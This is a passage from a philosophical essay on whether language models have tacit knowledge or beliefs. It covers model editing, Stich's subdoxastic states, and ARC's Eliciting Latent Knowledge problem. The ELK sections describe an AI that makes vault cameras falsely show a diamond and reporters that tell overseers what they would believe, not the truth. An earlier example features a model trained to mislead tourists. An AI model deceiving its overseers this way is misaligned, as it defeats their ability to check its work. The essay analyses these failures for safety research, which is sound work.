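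(u − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k),

where the dot stands for the dot product. The fraction measures how much x overlaps with k. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap.

Suppose the module originally gives "Paris" a score of 4 and "Rome" a score of 0, and the edit swaps them. A differently worded prompt about the tower starts with the same scores, and its key overlaps with the edited one by 0.9. The edit moves 3.6 points from "Paris" to "Rome", leaving 0.4 against 3.6, so the answer changes as intended. A prompt about the Louvre also starts at 4 and 0. With an overlap of 0.3, it ends at 2.8 against 1.2 and still produces "Paris". With an overlap of 0.6, it would end at 1.6 against 2.4, and the answer about the Louvre would change to "Rome" too.

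Meng and colleagues checked for both kinds of effect. Generalisation measures whether an edit changes the answers to prompts that mean the same thing, and specificity measures whether it leaves unrelated answers alone. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, though neither was perfect. In one example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin generated the claim that people walking there pass the Brandenburg Gate.

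If each prompt had its own memorised answer, editing one answer would leave the others unchanged. Budding therefore concludes that the edited module acts as a kind of common cause, and that the results are preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in some models. The experiments used early models, including GPT-J, but Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that later models have tacit knowledge too.

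An edit to the key at "Tower" affects other prompts whose keys resemble it, and prompts that repeat the name are the most likely to have such keys. Success with these prompts therefore suggests only that sentences naming the tower draw on a common store. A harder test would use prompts that describe the tower without naming it, or that depend on its location without asking for it. The remark about the Brandenburg Gate is an encouraging example of the second kind, but the model could have produced it by association alone, because a signal that favours "Berlin" may also favour words that often appear near it.

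In 2023, Hase and colleagues replicated the work and found that edits at other locations were about as effective as edits at the ones Meng and colleagues had used. Causal tracing might find where a fact resides without finding the best place to change it. For Budding, this means the method may not reliably locate the common cause. The cause may also extend over more than one layer, since networks often contain several layers that do much the same job.

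The replication affects what researchers can conclude from a successful edit. In the first section's worked example, a late layer changed the answer about Sydney by adding a strong signal, although the correct verdict had formed earlier. Writing a new answer into a component likewise shows that the component can control the output, but not that the old answer came from there. To test that, researchers need to remove or corrupt the component's original contents and see which answers get worse, which is closer to what causal tracing does.

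### Look-up tables

Schröder, in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. A look-up table has a separate entry for each input, so it has no common mechanism for inputs that share a pattern. If Davies is right about distributed networks, they have no common mechanism either. But a network can often handle a new sentence because the sentence resembles ones from its training, while a table gives no output for an input it has no entry for. A criterion for knowing a rule should distinguish between the two.

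Budding's weaker condition helps here because treating similar inputs in similar ways counts towards tacit knowledge. But loosening the criterion risks attributing tacit knowledge to lookup tables. A computer that looks up answers uses the same search routine for every entry, so all its transitions have a common mechanism, whatever pattern they share. If any common mechanism were enough, the table would count as having tacit knowledge of every rule that its answers happened to fit.

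Requiring the mechanism to be specific to the pattern excludes the search routine, because damage to the routine would destroy all the answers and no change to it would affect only the answers about the Eiffel Tower. Evans's speaker, by contrast, can lose one column of her grid and keep the rest.

Some tables meet even this stricter requirement. One example is a table with a single entry per landmark, which the system consults whenever a prompt concerns that landmark, whatever its wording. All the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and only those, then depend on one entry. It seems right for the requirement to admit this table, because nobody can derive the Eiffel Tower's location from a general rule, and people who know it have stored it too.

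A table of memorised sums is different, because addition does have a general rule and the table doesn't contain it. So whether stored entries are enough depends on what the system is supposed to know. The key-value store that Meng and colleagues describe could be a table of facts and still be the kind of mechanism that Davies requires. Editing it successfully would support the claim that the model tacitly knows a particular fact, but not the claim that it has mastered a rule for working out new facts.

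### States that carry information without being beliefs

A state can meet all of Davies's conditions without being a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the name "subdoxastic", meaning "below belief", to states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

Grammar is one example. People can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, but they usually can't explain how they can tell. Stich supposes that some state in them stores information about the grammar and helps to produce the judgement.

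In experiments on vision, the psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch appeared to float in front of or behind the rest. His subjects could report the depth but not the shift that produced it, although their visual systems must have registered the shift.

The third case is less clear-cut. E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl that differed only in the size of her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the picture with larger pupils, but most could not identify any difference.

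Stich proposes two features that distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. The first is access to consciousness. Normal adults can become aware of what they believe, and they will generally report it when asked if they are cooperative and have no motive to deceive. The second is inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones, while a subdoxastic state can help produce only a narrow range of beliefs.

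You might come to believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule belongs to English grammar, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the mechanism you use to understand speech, it will help you follow a conversation and have no influence on your opinion of Chomsky.

In the case of the photographs, the men's earlier state seems to have had only one of the two marks. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so they seem to have had a sort of access. Stich still resists calling the state a belief, because it was isolated. A man who noticed that the earlobes in one picture were enlarged would not have combined this with his state about the pupils to infer that several features were enlarged. On this view, a question about the pupils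 would lead the man to form a new belief rather than uncover one he already had. Similarly, when a language model gives the right answer after a hint, the hint may not have uncovered a belief the model already had.

Evans describes integration in terms of action, saying a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rat that has learned to avoid poisoned soup and a woman, Susie, who believes the soup contains cyanide. The rat's state leads to one kind of behaviour. Susie might refuse the soup, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. If she also thinks small doses give immunity, she might take a spoonful each day.

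### Which mark has a counterpart in a model?

Access to consciousness has at best a partial counterpart in a language model. There is no agreed test for whether a model has conscious experiences, which leaves only the ability to report beliefs. But a model can produce "I believe that Sydney is the capital" whether or not it has any access to its own states, because it learns from text in which people constantly report their beliefs. Stich points out that toddlers can often agree with a statement they believe before they can answer the question "Do you believe that?" A model may acquire both skills from the same text, so answering that question fluently is weak evidence that it has access to its own states.

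Requiring an actual report would also rule out latent knowledge from the start. Stich's condition is more lenient and concerns what a subject would say if nothing interfered. He would be willing to count a state as a belief if there were evidence that some mechanism was blocking access to it, but is far more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature nobody could report.

The tour company's model satisfies the lenient condition, since it reports the truth to staff. The model with the faulty late layer is more complicated. It would answer NO without that layer's contribution, so the layer was blocking a verdict that the model would otherwise have reported. The third number in its hidden state carries the same information as the blocked verdict, but neither answer word gives that number any weight, so it would not affect the output even if the late layer were removed.

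Inferential integration has a clearer counterpart, because it concerns what a state does. A tester can supply a new premise and see whether the model combines it with the information in question. For example, she might say that a visitor in Melbourne has an appointment at an embassy in the capital, and ask how far the drive is. The answer should be about 660 kilometres if the model uses Canberra as the capital, and about 880 if it uses Sydney.

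That answer might still come from memory, since travel websites list such distances. Stich's sentence about Chomsky suggests a better test, because it joins two things that have no ordinary connection. The tester could instruct the model to end its reply with "green" if Australia's parliament sits inland and "purple" if it sits on the coast, since no familiar association would produce the right colour. She would need many such cases, because a belief should combine with almost anything, and would have to check that the model can follow this kind of instruction when it has no difficulty with the fact.

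Suppose a state meets Davies's conditions but fails these tests. For example, it governs every answer to questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, but plays no part when the model plans a trip or draws a conclusion from a new premise. It is then an open question whether the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

The case for calling the state tacit knowledge is that it explains the model's answers and lets a researcher predict what will happen if she changes it. Knowing only that the answers conform to a rule would not allow that prediction. Budding uses "tacit knowledge" on these grounds and sets aside whether the state amounts to knowledge in any stronger sense. Critics of the term object that knowing the capital of France requires a concept of France and of what a capital is, and a state that contributes to only one kind of answer may not involve either.

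"Tacitly known, but not believed" seems the best description. A speaker who sincerely denies a rule of her own grammar is not lying, although a state inside her stores that rule. Likewise, a model would not be lying if it contradicted a state that was isolated in this way. Removing a motive to deceive would not correct its answer, because it would have no such motive. Someone would have to connect the state to the rest of the model's processing.

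The boundary between subdoxastic states and beliefs is not sharp. Stich describes subdoxastic states as having a comparatively limited range of inferences, which is a matter of degree. A state might guide answers, translations and summaries but not plans. Listing the tasks that draw on a state is more informative than arguing over whether it counts as a belief.

### The intervention test

Evans looked for evidence in the sentences that a speaker gains, loses or reinterprets. Researchers can cause the loss themselves by changing a chosen state in a model and running it again on the same inputs. They then test whether all the relevant answers change, and no others. As Budding argues, such an experiment provides an answer to Quine, because two systems that behave identically will react differently to the change if their internal causes differ.

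| What the altered part does | Answer to the original prompt | Other answers about the same fact | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the reply to one prompt | changes | stay the same | stay the same |
| Serves every answer about the fact | changes | change | stay the same |
| Serves every answer of any kind | changes | change | change |
| Carries information that nothing uses | stays the same | stay the same | stay the same |

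Only the second row fits tacit knowledge of the fact. The last row describes the third number in the worked example.

The researcher has to decide which answers are relevant before she makes the change, or she could fit the list to the results. For the fact about Canberra, the list might include rewordings of the question and the reverse question, which country has Canberra as its capital. The model's answers about the capital of Brazil and the population of Sydney should stay the same. If she includes only direct questions about the capital, a good result supports tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. If she adds the embassy and the colour words, the same intervention also tests for Stich's inferential integration.

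Actual results will rarely match a row exactly. Budding notes that the same units in a network often take part in several processes, so a change aimed at one fact may disturb others. If two layers hold the same information and the researcher alters only one, the other may keep the answers as they were, and she may wrongly conclude that the altered state does nothing. A sensible control is to make a random change of the same size and see whether it has a similar effect.

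Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), develops criteria for such tests from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a cause is, roughly, something one could change in order to change its effect. Budding applies these criteria to two methods from the technical literature and finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one identifies tacit knowledge.

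The choice of relevant answers matters especially when a model conceals information. Suppose a researcher alters the tour company's model so that the state representing Australia's capital now indicates Sydney. Staff who ask will hear "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Tourists may hear "Sydney" both before and after the change, because the company trained the model to give them that reply whether or not it is true. Someone who tested only the tourists' questions would wrongly conclude that the state had no effect on the model's answers.

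A model that the company had trained to mislead tourists about capitals in general might react differently. If it picks a false answer by avoiding the true one, making Sydney the true answer should lead it to name another city, such as Melbourne. The change in its response would show that the original false answer had depended on the model's information about the true one.

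## What the problem of eliciting latent knowledge assumes about knowing

A researcher who alters a model's record of Australia's capital can judge the effect because she knows that the capital is Canberra. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, asked how people could find out what a model knows when they cannot check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem through an imaginary vault. The question assumes that the model knows something and that a truthful report would express it.

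### The diamond and the two reporters

An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't follow what the system does, but the owner can watch the room through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries many sequences on the predictor, uses another model to estimate how a person would rate each predicted video, and carries out the sequence with the best estimated rating.

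A sequence of actions can get a good rating and still lose the diamond, because the video looks the same whether it shows the diamond, a convincing copy, or a picture that a robber has fixed in front of the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find actions that make the diamond look safe on all of them.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber puts up a picture and takes the real one, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label the right answers for situations they fully understand, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will still answer correctly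 in situations that people don't understand.

To work out what training might produce, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor is given the start of the video and the actions, and from these it computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, including those for the rest of the video. Real models are much messier, but a training method that is meant to work in every case should also work in this simple one.

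A *direct translator* computes the value of each node in the human net from the predictor's nodes. For example, the predictor might have a node for each point in space that records what is there, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

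| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | it is there | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | it is gone | no | no |
| A robber takes it behind a crooked picture | it is gone | no | no |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect picture | it is there | no | yes |

The two reporters answer differently only in the case of the perfect picture, which people can't label correctly. If the training set leaves that case out, both reporters get every question right, and their scores give no reason to prefer the translator. Including it favours the simulator. If 10 of 1,000 training situations involve a perfect picture and people label them "yes", the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

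Better labels don't remove the difficulty. A trusted person could stage the tampering herself and supply labels that would expose a reporter simulating an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could still get a perfect score by simulating the best-informed person possible. That reporter would fail if the vault's system used a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

### How the report uses the word "know"

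Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge. They play a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where the method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker wins only if the model gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. They think that for now "we can recognize knowledge when we see it".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lists some signs that a model knows the answer to a question. The question concerns something definite in the world, such as where a diamond is, and the right and wrong answers are very different. The thing has effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and the model can predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the model's computation correlates reliably with the diamond's location, and this correlation helps cause the model's good predictions. The model's prediction in the particular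 case also succeeds because of that feature.

These signs are close to Yetman's conditions for representation, since they require a state to carry information and the system to use it. They do not require the state to combine freely with other states, which beliefs do on Stich's account. Christiano and colleagues say that the signs together are strong evidence of knowledge, but that none of them is necessary and the final decision rests on human judgement.

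This is a reasonable way to refute proposals. We can show that a lie detector is useless by finding a flagrant lie that it misses, without first defining lying. Certifying that a detector works is harder, because someone has to say which of the doubtful cases it should catch. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit, and expect the field to have made a lot of progress by the time anyone argues over whether a model "really knew".

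They also restrict themselves to questions with an unambiguous answer, and call this the narrow version of the problem. If a machine assembles a strawberry atom by atom, they don't require the reporter to say whether it is really a strawberry. They think narrow answers may be enough for safety. People need to know that they are unharmed and that their cameras show what is happening, and if AI systems can ensure that much, people can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves.

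### A penalty for reading too far ahead

One of the proposed training methods uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes at the very end, after the predictor has worked out what happens in the room. A human simulator needs the video, whereas a direct translator can stop at the diamond. So the builder lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's states to read, and trains it to minimise

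E + a × P + b × R,

where E is its error on the labelled questions, P is the amount of computation the predictor needed to produce the states it reads, R is the reporter's own computation, and a and b are weights. Without the last term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The predictor computes the theft at step 40 and the rip at step 90. The direct translator can answer "no" after 40 steps. The human simulator needs 90, because the rip determines what a viewer will believe. Both answers match the label, but the translator's penalty is lower, so training should favour it.

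The breaker replies with a reporter that reads the predictor's states in order and stops as soon as it can answer. Like the translator, it answers once those states determine where the diamond is. But it also answers "yes" as soon as they show that a viewer will believe the diamond is there, even if they don't yet determine what happens to the diamond.

This shortcut only has to help occasionally in training. Suppose a fault at step 10 freezes the camera on an image of the diamond, and no viewer could notice. At step 60 the predictor computes that nobody comes. The direct translator answers "yes" after 60 steps, and the reporter with the shortcut gives the same correct answer after 10. Spotting the shortcut takes some computation, but much less than it saves if the predictor is very large. People's conclusions are correct throughout the training set, so the shortcut never produces an error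 there, and training selects it.

Later, a skilled robber tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At step 10, after the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but what a viewer will believe is already certain. The reporter answers "yes" and stops. At step 40, the robber takes the diamond.

The counterexample shows that this method can fail, but not how likely that is. It depends on a very large predictor and on training cases that happen to reward the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues count it as a defeat because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that several of them also penalised reporters for relying on too many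 of the predictor's states. Those that let the reporter choose which states to read ran into almost the same problem, because predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer states than determining what is true.

### Other things a predictor might represent

The reporter with the shortcut read accurate information from the predictor, but about the viewer instead of the diamond. A predictor that has to anticipate people will represent what they think as well as what has happened. In the vault example, it might keep track of what the guard believes, what the robber thinks the guard believes, and what an expert with access to every sensor would conclude. If the expert's conclusions matched the predictor's own throughout training, a reporter could learn to read the expert's instead. The difference would appear only when the predictor correctly predicted a trick good enough to fool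 the expert.

The predictor may not have one overall view that a reporter could find in a single place. Suppose three parts of the network each estimate whether the diamond is in the room, and the prediction follows the majority. A reporter that reads only one part will look reliable as long as that part agrees with the majority.

Other assumptions may not appear in any of the predictor's states. If the predictor represents two exits and never allows for another, it is in effect assuming that there is no third exit. The reporter has to infer this assumption from the lack of any representation of a third exit. But a reporter that is good at such inferences may also attribute assumptions to the predictor that it doesn't make.

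Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge only partly help with this problem. A state that represents the guard's opinion also improves the predictions, since a guard who thinks the diamond is safe won't raise the alarm. Telling this state apart from one about the diamond requires a case where the guard is wrong, and somebody can only pick such a case by knowing what really happened. The signs work well for judging an invented case in which all the facts are given, but they are much less useful for finding the right state in a real network.

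### Flint's search for a physical definition

A purely physical definition of knowledge would be a better guide. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looked for one that would apply to a system's internals without relying on its answers. Flint wanted to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner has built up an understanding of its owners' psychology, or whether a model has learned enough about its own training to deceive the people running it. Every definition Flint tried had counterexamples.

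The simplest account of knowledge is that an object contains knowledge to the extent that it resembles what the knowledge is about. This account fits a chart that resembles a coast, but not the same chart stored as zeros and ones in a computer's memory, which looks nothing like the coast.

Mutual information avoids that problem. It measures how much we learn about one thing from the state of another. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, it takes three yes-or-no questions to find it. A note that gives the box makes all three unnecessary, so it carries 3 bits of information about the location. A note that only narrows the location to the first four boxes carries 1 bit. The stored chart has high mutual information with the coast, as it should.

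A rock in orbit around the Earth also carries an enormous amount of information about human affairs, because light from the Earth leaves microscopic marks on its surface. Flint then counted only information in digital form, which excludes the rock. But on that definition, a computer that merely records everything in front of it knows more than a person who forgets the details but understands how things work.

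Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, describes a computer-driven go-kart that sees a right turn coming and plans for it. If someone magically swapped the turn for a left one at the last moment, the go-kart would do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. Flint proposes to measure knowledge by the size of this difference. Another go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it. By this measure, it has no knowledge of the turn even if it records everything on a hard drive, which seems right.

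The counterexample is a ship whose crew draw an accurate chart of a coast. The ship sinks before anyone uses the chart, so nobody's actions ever depend on it. It would still be strange to say that no knowledge had accumulated on board.

An obvious reply is that the crew would have steered by the chart if they had survived. Flint answers that the ship may have been heading into a storm that was certain to destroy it. That doesn't seem to answer the reply, because the crew could have had the ability to use the chart without ever getting the chance, just as a wine glass packed in foam is fragile even if nothing will ever strike it.

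Deciding how much help a user may have is harder. With a good enough laboratory, someone could perhaps read human history off the rock. Charlie Steiner, replying to Flint, suggests that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect people to be around who can read it. For a language model, the natural candidate for the reader is the rest of the network. Information would then count as knowledge if the model's later computations could use it. If only an outside probe could extract it, it would be more like the marks on the rock. Researchers can test this by changing the task and seeing whether the model starts to use the information.

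### Four standards for a belief

Flint wanted a definition that would cover rocks and ships as well as computers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask the narrower question of when it is useful to treat an internal state of a language model as a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most of what the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unfamiliar language, where we have to start by assuming she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

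A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it has identified a belief. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled claims, whose truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy and tested them on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they included negations.

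*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when the wording changes. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup; otherwise it would be hard to say what the model takes the world to be like. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to 1. A probing method called contrast-consistent search uses this idea. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that represented what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

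*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. Without it, nobody could use a probe trained on questions with known answers to decode a model's answers to questions without them. They note some evidence that models may not meet the requirement. In an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the pattern that separated true statements about cities from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences.

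*Use* requires the model to draw on the state as a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks the model what to take on a walk in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. This test is harder to design than one for grammar because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. True beliefs also help a model deceive people, for example.

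These standards do not easily exclude the kind of state a human simulator would use, which represents what a well-informed person would say. Such a state is mostly accurate, fairly coherent, and likely to be uniform across subjects. It may also pass the test of use, since language models learn from human writing and gain a lot from predicting what people would say. The most informative tests of use would be tasks where truth and common opinion lead to different results. For example, a researcher could ask a model to predict the output of a short program that most programmers misread. If changing the state makes the model's correct prediction wrong, the state contains more than common opinion.

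Uniformity can also fail when there clearly is knowledge. In a counterexample from the contest, the Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a claim depends on the order in which it detected things. A probe that always looks in the same place would find nothing useful, even though the claims are stored in the predictor. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better tools could search in the right places, which would restore uniformity. This suggests that uniformity mainly measures how well people can read a belief.

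Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have any state that meets their standards for belief. If no state does, they think it would be much less helpful to describe the models as having beliefs. A reporter might still extract useful answers from such a model, but those answers would not be reports of what the model believed.

### Reading knowledge or building it

The vault's predictor could have all the relevant information and still lack the belief that the reporter is supposed to express. The predictor's states might be like Stich's subdoxastic states, which carry information but combine with few other states in inference.

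Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with cubic zirconia, a cheap artificial stone. A viewer can't see any difference on the video. The predictor gets the brightness of the pixels right because one of its states tracks the stone's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light, which is about 2.2 for cubic zirconia and 2.4 for diamond. The state affects nothing else, including the predictor's estimates of what a jeweller would pay for the stone and whether the owner would call the police.

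To answer "The diamond is a fake", the reporter has to connect the refractive index with the idea of a fake. If the predictor never makes that connection, the reporter draws the conclusion itself, much as a jeweller can conclude from an instrument's reading that a stone is a fake without the instrument knowing that it is.

The predictor may have the concept of a fake somewhere else. Christiano and colleagues list the ability to predict how people talk about a subject as one sign of knowledge, and a predictor that can do this has presumably learned what people mean by "fake". But it could have both the concept and the measurement without ever connecting them, which is the kind of isolation Stich describes.

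Even in the standard example of direct translation, the translator has to construct some answers. One possible value for the diamond's location in the human net is "out of the country". The predictor has no such node, so the translator works out the answer from the positions. Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that reasons in terms of low-level physics. To say how many people are in the room, a translator would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and finally bodies. At some point the translation becomes as demanding as recognising people in a photograph, and it seems misleading to call it looking up what the predictor already thinks.

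There is probably no sharp line between a reporter discovering what the predictor knows and building its own conclusion from the predictor's information, but interventions can show which a case is closer to. If changing the state for the refractive index also changed the predictor's expectations about the jeweller and the police, the predictor would already be treating the stone as a fake, and the reporter would have discovered this. If only the pixels changed, the reporter would have built the conclusion itself.

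Some human concepts have no good counterpart in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question a model that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in a way these people would attribute to miasma, the model's answer should be that miasma was present. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the answer should be that miasma was not the cause. In both cases the model has no belief about miasma to report, so answering requires a choice about how to fit what it represents into a mistaken vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside as a problem for philosophy.

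A model that represents only constantly changing physical fields may not represent any object as lasting from one minute to the next. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still requires it to say "yes" when someone asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, if it is the same chair. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a replica, the model must not say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The requirement concerns why the chair looks the same, and an explanation of that can be right or wrong even if the model has no concept of a chair.

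This suggests a reply to the worry about isolated states. The owner of the vault wants to know whether the stone is a fake, and doesn't need the predictor to believe that it is. The reporter only has to be right about things that already guide the predictor's predictions. If a state helps the predictor predict the pixels correctly, its information is reliable enough to be worth reading. A reporter has nothing to elicit if no state carries information about the swap. On this view, the problem requires no more of the predictor than tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

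The reply is convincing about the predictor but helps less with the reporter, because a state can be useful even when it is unclear which English sentence expresses it. A large predictor has so many states that many different rules for turning them into answers will fit all the labels. Some of those rules will give wrong answers about fakes and thefts that people can't detect.

If a researcher changes the predictor's states that represent a theft but keeps the predicted video the same, a direct translator will change its answer and a human simulator won't. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed selecting for direct translators by rewarding reporters whose answers change in this way. ARC replied that a human simulator could use the predictor's states as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then change too,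 but for reasons unrelated to the theft. To penalise that, someone would have to know how the answer should change, and nobody does in the cases that matter most.

### ARC's work since 2021

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC's work no longer centres on training a reporter. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a model behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it against those predictions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

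*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that ARC wants to estimate how often a model would fail from its parameters, rather than by running it on many inputs and counting failures. The estimate would include failures too rare to appear in any sample. This approach avoids asking what the model believes, because it estimates how often the model will do something.

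The plan's list of ingredients does not include eliciting latent knowledge. The closest item is mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault example, this would mean checking whether the camera shows a diamond because there is one. The item is listed as optional. According to the account, it is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to turn it into a precise conjecture.

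The distinction between the two reporters still applies to another part of the plan. ARC would still need a way to score outcomes, and a system should have to improve the world to score well, not just make its user think that the world has improved. According to the account, this is a real technical problem that ARC has spent very little time on recently.

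## Experiments that compare a model's outputs with each other

Most companies that sell access to a language model don't let outsiders read its internal states, so most researchers couldn't build a reporter like the one in the vault example. Researchers can still ask a model the same question in two ways and compare the answers. If the model fails with the first prompt and succeeds with the second, either it already had the information or the second prompt supplied it.

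### Reading a probability and asking a question

Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities that language models assign to strings with the answers the same models give when prompted. They tested six models that are now several generations old: three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If a model's answers perfectly reflected its own predictions, the two measurements would match. For example, the model would give "are" the same probability as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" and as the answer to a question about which word is most likely to come next.

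Hu and Levy gave models four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judging whether a single sentence was good English, and picking the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared reading the model's probabilities directly with three ways of prompting it for an answer. The direct method nearly always scored best. Its results also agreed less with the prompted ones when the task was less like predicting the next word, and when the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

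Based on these results, Hu and Levy place competence in the probabilities, against Katzir's view that a model's failures are always failures of competence. But some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. In the task with single sentences, a model had to answer Yes to good sentences and No to bad ones, while the direct reading only tested whether it ranked the two sentences of a pair correctly. A model with a misplaced threshold could rank the sentences correctly and still answer Yes to both, which scores 50%, the same as guessing. Worked examples in the prompt might have moved that threshold, but Hu and Levy used none. When they showed both sentences at once, accuracy rose for every model that had been doing better than chance, though the direct reading was still usually more accurate.

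A small test in Mandarin had the opposite result. GPT-3.5 picked the better of two sentences about 80% of the time when Hu and Levy asked it, but only 60% of the time when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. They suggest that a Chinese sentence with nothing before it is a difficult input for a model optimised for English, and that the Chinese question provided helpful context. If they are right, the probability of a sentence on its own is also a measure of performance, which the test conditions can hinder. It seems safer to credit a model with what the better of the two measurements shows than to equate either one with its competence.

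### A base model and a story about keys

Comparing sentence probabilities doesn't require a model to follow instructions, so it is especially useful with base models, which have not learned to treat a question as a request for an answer. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used this method to run the false-belief test, which psychologists devised for children. In one of the stories, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her move them in only some versions. The text ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the model passes if it gives the higher probability to the place where Ed would expect them.

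The test has 12 stories in 16 versions each. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran it on 17 models and looked most closely at OLMo 2, a family whose training text is public, which let them check that the stories were not in it. The largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, favoured the hall in 97.9% of the "thinks" versions where Ed misses the move. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a base model unable to use an answer format may still show competence in its probabilities. The experiment supports the point about probabilities but does not show that these base models would fail with an answer format, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not also test them on the stories in such a format.

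The success is also less impressive than it looks. Half the versions replace "thinks" with an action, as in "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The table gives the share of correct completions for two of the base models.

| Story | Wording | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed misses the move | "goes to get" | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| Ed misses the move | "thinks" | 93.8% | 97.9% |
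| Ed watches the move | "goes to get" | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| Ed watches the move | "thinks" | 18.8% | 35.4% |

With "thinks", both models usually favour the hall even when Ed has just seen the keys moved to the study. Averaged over the two kinds of story, the larger model gets 79% right with "goes to get" but only 67% with "thinks", the wording that had seemed to bring out the ability.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the models learned a pattern from their training text. People tend to write "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right, so "thinks" makes the models less likely to predict the keys' real location. They cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, as evidence that the verb affects people in a similar way, although the effect is much more lopsided in models.

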